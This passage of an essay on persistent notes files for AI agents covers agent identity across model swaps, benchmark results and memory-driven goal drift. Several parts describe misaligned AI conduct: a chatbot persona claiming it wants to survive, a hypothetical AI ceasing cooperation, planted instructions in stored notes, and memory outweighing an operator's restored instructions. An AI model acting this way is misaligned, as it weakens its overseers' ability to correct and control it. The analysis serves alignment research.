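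The experimenters supplied those memories, whereas *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied records that one model had produced and another inherited. In one shopping task, the small model Qwen3.5-4B normally searched with short queries and bought the wrong item. When it received the history of a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, it wrote more detailed queries and bought the right one. When the larger model received the small model's history, it mentioned the budget and checked its work less often, almost as rarely as the small model did.

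To measure this, Choi and colleagues let v_X be how often the earlier model shows some habit, v_Y how often the new model shows it with its own history, and v_X→Y how often the new model shows it after inheriting the earlier one's. The shift is

(v_X→Y − v_Y)/(v_X − v_Y)

which is 0 if the new model keeps its own habit and 1 if it fully adopts the earlier model's. If the small model used four words per query, the large one ten, and the small one eight with the inherited history, the shift would be 4/6, or about two thirds.

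Summarising the history reduced this effect. When a stronger model took over from a weaker one, the summary raised the average success score for the Qwen pair from 23.7 to 29.9. When the weaker model took over, it lowered the score from 28.6 to 14.7, perhaps because it also removed useful information. A full transcript can therefore pass on some of the old model's working habits to the new one, which a one-line note of the budget would not do.

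How well notes work after a change of model also depends on their format. Kang and colleagues report that Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, found that memories in fixed fields worked reliably. With condensed notes in ordinary language, accuracy shifted by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on which model replaced which.

### Two copies of the file

Suppose the operator copies the budget file to a second server on Monday night and starts an assistant on each server. On Tuesday both assistants read "400 euros at most", and each buys a bicycle for 390 euros. Each has followed the rule in its notes, but the user has spent 780 euros.

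In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit discusses people who divide in a similar way. He analyses survival in terms of psychological continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of memories, intentions, traits and the like. If one person split into two, both would be continuous with the original, but they couldn't both be identical to the original because they aren't identical to each other. Parfit concludes that continuity is what matters, and that the question of which one is really the original may have no further answer.

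Both copies of the assistant are equally continuous with Monday's session, though the link is weak. The two sessions have similar dispositions, but these come from training and are shared by every other customer's assistant. Monday's session passed on only the budget line. Parfit's conclusion also leaves a practical problem, because the user can spend the 400 euros only once.

In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) define a lasting agent by its recorded identity, its memory, and its own software, which includes its prompts, tools and policies. The model, the harness and the computer are replaceable. Two copies can have the same recorded identity, memory and software, so Zhao and Zhao also require a traceable history and permission to continue as that agent, and this permission isn't copied along with the memory.

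Zhao and Zhao's software moves an agent by stopping the old copy, saving and checking its records, and starting the new copy with a higher authority number. The software then rejects actions that carry an older number. Zhao and Zhao moved one working agent between computers and from OpenAI's Codex to Claude Code, and its identity record, memory and task history survived. In a separate supervised test, five round trips between Codex and another system succeeded at the first attempt. Zhao and Zhao don't claim that the agent behaved the same afterwards. The authority number also can't stop a rogue copy that has its own working password for, say, a shop, because the shop doesn't check the number.

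### Two sessions writing to one file

Now suppose there is only one file, but the user has the assistant open on a phone and a laptop at the same time. Both sessions read "Left to spend: 400 euros". The phone session buys a helmet for 60 euros and changes the figure to 340. The laptop session, still working from 400, buys lights for 50 euros and overwrites the figure with 350, but the user has only 290 euros left. If a later session relies on the file and buys a bicycle for 340 euros, the three purchases total 450 euros, even though each session did its sums correctly.

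The earlier equation, (y, f′) = M(x, f), assumes that one session finishes before the next begins. If two sessions run at once, the final contents of the file depend on which one writes last. The harness could let only one session use the file at a time, or reject a session's write if the file has changed since that session read it. A file that sessions can only add to would also help, because both purchases would stay on record and a later session could add them up.

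The shared file links the two sessions only when one reads what the other has written. Until then, the laptop session has no information about the helmet. Zhao and Zhao avoid the problem by allowing only one authorised copy to act at a time. They leave open how several coordinated copies should work, and how to merge memories that have diverged.

### Model, file, pair or character

The answers in the four cases depend on what we count as the agent. Here "the file" means a particular stored file with its own history, so a copy is a second file.

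| What the agent is | Same model, another file | Another model, same file | Copied file | Two sessions, one file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Same agent | New agent | One agent in two places | One agent |
| The file | Another agent | Same agent | Two agents with a shared past | One agent |
| The pair | Another agent | New agent | Two agents with a shared past | One agent |
| The character | Same if the character stays the same | Same if the character stays the same | One character, until the copies diverge | One character, if both sessions keep it up |
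| Zhao and Zhao's account | Another agent | Same agent, if authorised | Only the authorised copy continues it | Allowed only under an explicit policy |

If the agent is the model, all customers share the same agent, and what happened in a user's earlier sessions has no bearing on which agent it is. If the agent is the file, it survives a change of model even when the new model doesn't use the notes. If the agent is the model and the file together, every model upgrade ends it, even one that users wouldn't notice.

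The character is the most natural answer for someone who just chats with the assistant. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a "virtual" entity tied to a thread of memory that runs through a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a particular piece of hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, a post on the debate, compares this entity to a website's shopping cart, which is real and lasting although no single machine contains it. According to the post, the philosopher Jonathan Birch links Chalmers's view to Parfit's and rejects it.

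Monday and Tuesday are separate conversations, so the file has to connect them. One line about a budget connects them only weakly, while a full log would connect them much more strongly, even if the model couldn't edit it. The character alone isn't enough to identify an agent because, as *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) points out, two agents can have the same persona and accumulate different memories. For example, the shop could give every customer's assistant the same cheerful manner, and each would still have its own budget to keep to.

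Zhao and Zhao's account is the most useful one for the bicycle case because it determines which assistant may spend the money. It doesn't predict what that assistant will do, which requires knowing both the model and the file. On their account, Monday's and Tuesday's sessions belong to one lasting agent because the same file continued under the same operator, with no rival copy.

### Asking the model

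*The Artificial Self*, a 2026 paper, also reports experiments on which of these things models would prefer to be. Researchers gave each model a description of its identity in its instructions, then asked it to rate how much it would like to switch to each of several others. One description identified the model with its weights, another with its character. The models consistently disliked a description that contradicted itself.

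*Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, a follow-up post, reports 4,200 trials with five models and more of these contradictory descriptions. On average, the models again preferred the coherent version of each identity. But when a model's own instructions gave it a contradictory identity, that identity got the highest average rating in 36 of 48 setups and the second highest in the other 12.

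GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 account for most of this, as they always preferred whatever identity they had been given. The more capable models did so less often. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions but sometimes justified keeping the identity anyway, for instance by treating the contradictory sentences as a test and ignoring them. GPT-5.2 preferred a minimal description to all the others.

These ratings show what a model will endorse after reading a particular text, which is weak evidence about what the agent is. If the budget file also contained the sentence "You are the same assistant that spoke to this customer on Monday", some models would probably agree with it, even if the operator had written the file that morning.

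## How does a notes file change what models do?

Comparing a model's results on the same tasks with and without notes reveals more about how the notes affect it than asking the model which assistant it is. Few experiments do this cleanly. Researchers often also change who writes the notes, or they compare a notes file with another way of saving past information instead of with no notes.

Results are relevant to agency when notes change what the system tries to do, or let it adapt or keep to a plan after the contents of its context window are gone. A higher score with notes doesn't alone make a system more of an agent, since a calculator would also raise a model's score on arithmetic.

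### Notes against a short context window

Khan and Lipizzi's trip-planning test comes close to the ideal comparison. Agents recalled none of the user's constraints without a store and most of them with one. In another condition, agents had no store but were instructed to restate every constraint in each reply. They recalled everything, because their replies kept the constraints in view, as a notes file would.

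Repeating every constraint at every turn takes a lot of compute, because the model has to write and reread them all. By turn 25, a store that filtered out duplicates used less compute than repetition for all four models and was just as accurate.

In another experiment, the harness checked before each action whether the agent had already done something equivalent. Khan and Lipizzi allowed a fixed amount of time per turn for these checks and varied only how fast the store responded. With a store inside the same program, two models took no redundant actions. With a delay of 110 milliseconds, there was no time for even one check, and on average 7.2 of 12 actions were redundant. In effect, the experiment compared agents that could read their notes with agents that couldn't. Both experiments concern only performance, because the agents' goals stayed the same throughout.

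*InfiAgent* (2026) describes software that keeps the state of a long task in files. Replacing these files with a long prompt that contained a compressed version of the earlier work substantially reduced coverage of the task and made results vary more from run to run, even with models that have large context windows. Part of the loss may come from the compression, which can drop details that a file would keep.

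In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, Nijkamp, Pakhomov and Koul (2026) describe a much longer trial, in which an agent spent ten days reproducing a published reinforcement learning result while a person checked on it once a day. The agent kept files at several levels, one for each time scale, and each level summarized the one below it within a length limit. It kept track of the work through every context reset, and its early notes on how to operate changed its later behavior with no change to the weights. Kenton and colleagues look for this kind of adaptation in an agent, so the result is more direct evidence about agency than a recall score. But a single trial can't show how much of the success came from the files.

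### When a second model keeps the notes

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, left the acting model unchanged and added a second model to take notes for it. At every step, the second model reads the last eight messages, updates a bank of facts and past attempts, and decides whether to send the acting model a reminder. The acting model can't write to the bank, so the bank is another model's summary rather than the acting model's own file.

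| Test | Acting model | Tasks | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 85 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 278 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 278 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

On the command-line tasks, the gain comes to seven extra tasks for Sonnet and two for Opus, and two could easily be chance.

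In all four rows the second model was Opus 4.6, so Sonnet had help from a stronger model as well as notes. A further comparison on the customer-service tasks suggests that the stronger model's help mattered more than the notes. Sonnet completed 153 of the 278 tasks alone and 170 with the full system, slightly fewer than in the main test. With a helper that sent reminders but had no stored notes, it completed 169. Adding the notes led to eight more successes on airline tasks and three more on retail, but ten fewer on telecom. Wu and colleagues prefer the full system because it improved on Sonnet's own results in all three areas, whereas Sonnet did worse on airline tasks with the helper without notes than it did alone.

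Sonnet completed 163 tasks when it instead saw the entire bank at every step. This condition is the most like loading a notes file at the start of a session, and it gave a little over half of the full system's gain.

Wu and colleagues focused mainly on cases where an agent still has information but no longer acts on it, which they call "behavioral state decay". In one conversation, a customer claimed to have Gold status with an airline, although the agent's own lookup had shown a regular member. The agent paid compensation based on the customer's claim when it worked without the second model, whereas with the second model it was reminded to rely on verified records. These are performance results too, but a system that stops following its own rules in this way would also do badly on Bratman's test of keeping to a plan.

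### Notes that go unwritten, unread or wrong

Some models have had trouble writing notes. *mem-agent* (2025) reports a test of ten models on 57 tasks involving linked text files about a user. In 11 tasks, the model had to add new information to the files and then retrieve it in a second run. Claude Opus 4.1, at that time Anthropic's most capable model, got none of the 11 right, possibly because of a problem with the file-editing tool. A small model, Qwen3-4B, also got none right at first, but got eight after training on this kind of file work. The test had no condition without files, so it measures how well models keep notes but not how much the notes help.

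Khan and Lipizzi's agents had the opposite trouble. They saved a great deal and then searched it only once.

Wrong notes may be worse than missing ones. According to *InfiAgent*, if a model writes a false conclusion to a file, the error can spread to later steps, and keeping state in files doesn't improve the model's reasoning. A false note can also keep the model from discovering the mistake. Suppose a payment fails on Monday because of a brief fault, and the shopping assistant writes "shop A doesn't accept cards". On Tuesday it reads the note and goes to shop B. It does the same every week after that, so it never tries a card at shop A again and never corrects the note. Each time, it might add "used shop B because shop A doesn't accept cards". A later session would then find several notes that agree, all based on one failed payment.

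Wu and colleagues saw a mild form of this, in which the second model occasionally passed on a guess with too much confidence. In one of their tests, memory made results slightly worse overall. When Qwen3.5-27B, without special training, took notes for a larger model on command-line tasks, the average reward fell from 0.709 to 0.693 and the number of solved tasks from 56 to 54. Training the note-taker on when to intervene raised the reward slightly, to 0.734, and the number of solved tasks to 58.

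Stored notes can also carry instructions that an attacker planted in one session into later ones.

Even an accurate record of the past can make a model less dependable. *No Reset* (2026) compares models that start each task afresh with the same models doing a sequence of tasks in one session. In the single session, DeepSeek v4 Pro's average score fell by 5.3 to 6.3 percentage points in each of three settings. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 held steady on average but became less consistent. Across the three models, the share of tasks solved in every run fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and setting. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, the average score changed by only 0.2 points, while the share of tasks solved in all three runs fell by 7.6 points.

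A model can become less consistent while its average success rate stays the same. A model that solves one task in all three runs and another in only one has four successes out of six. If it instead solves each task twice, it still has four, but a user can no longer count on it for either task. For an assistant that spends someone's money, that consistency may matter more than the average. However, the experiment carried forward the session itself, and a short notes file would carry much less irrelevant text.

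### GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with one harness and 70.3 per cent with another. The lower score came from the standard harness, which carries forward notes the model selects, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The higher score came from the "provider adapter", which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations.

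Fuller figures exist for the slightly older GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores at each setting for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness, with chosen notes | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
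| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The setting hardly matters with the adapter but matters a great deal with notes, perhaps because a model that sees only its notes has to reason at length to reconstruct the game before every move. The "max" run cost about $17,300 with the adapter, compared with $26,100 with notes.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans and insights behind the moves. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Patel had the same complaint about Claude Code's summaries.

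OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result because its post recommends the company's own programming interface, but ARC Prize later found an even larger gap in points with GPT-6 Astra. Retained reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the score still rose from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent with the reasoning setting at "none", when there should be little or nothing to retain. Compaction is the likelier cause of that increase.

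The adapter's record of past reasoning is also state, but the model doesn't choose what goes into it, so it is closer to an automatic log than to a notes file. Faisal describes another such log, in the system that won Alexis Fox and co-authors first place in the contest's track for papers. The system stores everything the model has seen and done and lets the model search that record with code. On these games, fuller records kept by software seem to beat notes that the model selects. These results don't measure what the notes themselves contribute, which would require a run with the standard harness and no notes.

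GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for its notes, in which "retract10 to2" was one step in a plan for moving parts of a puzzle, and kept lists of objects, coordinates and unfinished plans. In a different harness that could run code, it also wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one to predict patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what it saw. A stored program is a skill in written form, which is hard to reconcile with the view that notes can record facts but not know-how.

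These results are mostly about performance. But OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was better at following coherent strategies from move to move when its reasoning was retained, which bears on agency, at least over the course of a game.

### Amnesia and changing goals

So far the notes have affected how well a system pursues a goal somebody else gave it. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) argues that notes can also change the goal it acts on. He uses "alignment" to mean how well an AI's goals and values match what people want of it, and "memory" to mean any learning during use that lasts beyond a session.

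Herd begins with people who have dense anterograde amnesia, a condition he has studied. Damage to the inner part of both temporal lobes prevents them from forming new memories, while the rest of the brain is intact. Such a person could do simple office work by consulting written instructions, but almost every job has details that people learn as they go. Even a data entry worker improves by noticing common errors, and a supervisor can help with a remark such as "watch that these two fields aren't reversed". With an amnesic worker, the supervisor can only keep lengthening the instructions. Developers of AI agents do much the same, and Herd says they reportedly find it just as maddening.

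Herd argues that companies have a strong economic reason to give agents memory, because a worker with amnesia can't learn and is hard to employ. Those agents will then also be subject to whatever effects memory has on their goals.

The second half of the argument is that a new belief can change people's conduct as much as a new value would, because how they act on their values depends on what they believe. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian. Herd imagines an AI trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people, which concludes that some animals or AIs are people too and stores that as a memory. From then on, it applies the same values to them. Similarly, the shopping assistant might write after two returned orders that this customer regrets buying things. It could then start talking the customer out of purchases, still with the aim of being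 helpful.

In both cases, the goal is arguably the same and only a belief is new. Herd more or less grants this, since he writes of *functional* changes to goals. Even so, a developer who tested the model before release tested it with its old beliefs, so the results no longer match its behavior.

Developers can't just stop an agent from storing new beliefs, because useful learning also consists of new beliefs. Herd sees no neat way to separate harmless beliefs, such as "TPS reports should be filed in the folder ./Reports/TPS", from those that may not be, such as "LLM agents are a type of person". He also expects that an agent that reflects on its stored conclusions might make them more coherent until they stop changing. He doesn't predict whether the values it settled on would be good.

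Herd's evidence in 2025 was weak. Some ChatGPT users had reported a chat persona, often called Nova, that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, and people speculated that ChatGPT's memory feature helped produce it. Others had let models talk to each other at length and reported that the models made radical statements. Herd had not tried to reproduce either result. He proposed testing the idea by giving agents memory in simple text-based worlds, where they wouldn't need to be very competent. At the time, he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning, but file tools have since made such agents common.

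A commenter called plex replied that memory is one of the main reasons most current alignment work will fail on future systems. Herd thought this was too pessimistic, arguing that an agent with memory still has a language model at its core, so training that model well still helps, though it probably leaves a gap. StanislavKrym suggested one possible failure: an AI trained to obey could conclude that its own widespread use is bad for humanity and stop cooperating. Herd called this one of many possible outcomes for such an agent and said it was very hard to predict which would occur.

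Noosphere89 agreed that advanced AI will have memory but disputed part of the argument. Noosphere89 wrote that models can't learn anything new after release except in context, and that learning in context is "way too weak to matter". If so, a notes file wouldn't shift a model's goals very far either. But later experiments that compared text with weight updates found that text had large effects on some tasks. Another commenter, Raphael Roche, thought ChatGPT seemed more intelligent and appeared to share his values as its memory file filled up. That is one user's impression, and a model with notes on a user's values can appear to share them without any change in its own aims.

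### Restoring the instructions but not the memory

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, reports a small experiment of roughly the kind that Herd wanted. Tallam divides an agent into five layers that change at different speeds:

| Layer | Contents | How easily people can inspect it | Governance load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights from the first, general stage of training | Only through behaviour | 0.07 |
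| 2 | Later training in how to behave | Only through behaviour | 0.08 |
| 3 | A written self-description, such as a character file | Easily | 0.02 |
| 4 | Stored memories | Partly | 0.61 |
| 5 | Changes to the weights during use | Hardly at all | 0.90 |

The layers together make up the agent's state, and the state changes by the rule

x_t+1 = M(x_t, u_t, e_t, a_t)

where x_t is the contents of all five layers at time t, u_t is the user's request, e_t is feedback from the surroundings, a_t is what the agent did, and M is everything that updates the layers. This is again a state machine. In the shopping assistant, the first two layers never change and the fifth is missing, so the notes file in layer 4 does all the changing, unless the assistant also edits a description of itself.

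"Governance load" is Tallam's score for how hard a layer is to supervise. It equals

μc(1 − r)/(o + 0.05)

where μ is how often the layer changes, c how strongly it affects what comes after, r how easily people can reverse a change and o how easily they can observe it, all between 0 and 1. For memory the values are 0.70, 0.80, 0.35 and 0.55, which gives 0.364/0.60, or 0.61. Tallam chose these numbers as illustrations, and the one for reversibility seems low for a plain text file, which a harness can restore from an old copy.

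People can read a memory file without knowing how strongly its contents will influence later decisions. Tallam therefore expects a "ratchet". If an operator edits an agent's self-description and later undoes the edit, the agent may not go back to how it was, because it stored memories in the meantime.

The experiment used the small model GPT-4.1-mini. Its original self-description told it to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty, and the edited one told it to be concise and decisive. With the edited description, the model received a series of messages from a user who wanted quick answers, and decided whether to store them. Then it faced five awkward decisions, such as whether to install an urgent security patch that might break a large customer's system. A second model, GPT-4.1, rated the answers from 1 to 7.

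| Self-description | Memory | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Fit with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | None | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | None | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | Stored | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Careful again | Kept from before | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the rating for decisive style from 2.0 to 7.0. After Tallam restored the careful description, the rating was still 3.4 points above where it began, so 68% of the change remained. But anyone who read only the self-description would have concluded that the agent was back to normal.

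The content of the memories makes this result less surprising. In one of the messages, the user asked the model to remember that "speed and momentum matter more than completeness in the first response". A model that stored this and later gave short, decisive answers was doing what the user had asked. The experiment had no condition in which the model received the same messages under the careful description from start to finish, so it can't show whether the temporary edit had a lasting effect. The 0.68 may reflect only a user's preference outweighing an operator's instruction. The experiment also used only five tasks and one model, and Tallam calls the result preliminary.

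The ratchet effect is also easy to reverse in this case, because the weights never changed. If the operator had restored both the memory file and the self-description, the system would have been exactly what it was at the start. Changes to the weights would be harder to find and undo, unless someone had kept a copy of the old ones. Tallam advises reviewing an agent as often as its deepest changing layer changes, and comparing its behaviour over time instead of approving edits one by one.

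This experiment is missing a condition, but it is still more relevant to agency than the benchmark scores are. The stored text changed how the system weighed caution against speed, contrary to its current instructions. The preference was no longer simply the operator's, but it came from the user, so it doesn't meet the enactivists' demand that the system have goals of its own.

### A 2023 argument for stateless products

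Two years before Herd's post, two commenters beneath a transcript of a Bankless podcast interview debated whether companies would build products with lasting state. One thought reliability would rule it out. Large internet services consist of many small stateless programs, which engineers like because they can test them thoroughly and know that the version in use is the one they tested. The commenter thought that a company that had got a model to work well would not let it keep changing. The weights would stay fixed, but a new session could still load a log of the previous one, which people could read and any other model could use.

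The other commenter was about 75 per cent persuaded, and noted that one of the first restrictions on Microsoft's Bing chatbot was a limit on the length of conversations. The commenter's remaining doubt was about personal assistants, because one that remembers earlier conversations might be so appealing that companies would accept some unreliability, and in entertainment they might not want much reliability anyway.

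ChatGPT could save notes about its users by early 2024, and memory is now a normal feature of chatbots and programming assistants. But the model inside these products remained stateless, as the first commenter had predicted. In the comments on Herd's post in 2025, gwern observed that ChatGPT either had information from another session or did not, and was "never 'in between'". We would expect this if software looks up old text and adds it to the model's input, whereas training on each user's chats should produce vaguer recall. Another commenter gave an engineering reason against training separate weights for each user. This would tie each user to particular machines, and OpenAI needs to send any request to whichever machine is free.

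The worry about reliability has also held up fairly well, since consistency fell in the persistent sessions of *No Reset*. But people can't read some of the stored context, contrary to what was expected. Codex's compacted conversations contain an encrypted item, and even ARC Prize, which ran the test, can't see the reasoning GPT-6 Astra relied on in its games.

The first commenter also thought stateless products would be safer. On this view, power-seeking probably comes from an overall goal, such as making more money, which amounts to a running total that the system tries to raise. A system gains nothing from improving its future position if it keeps no total and another model may replace it before the next move. A notes file removes part of that protection. The shopping assistant could write "saved this customer 212 euros so far" and update the figure every week, and any model that took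 over the file would find the total. That model would try to raise the number only if its training, its instructions or something else in the notes led it to.
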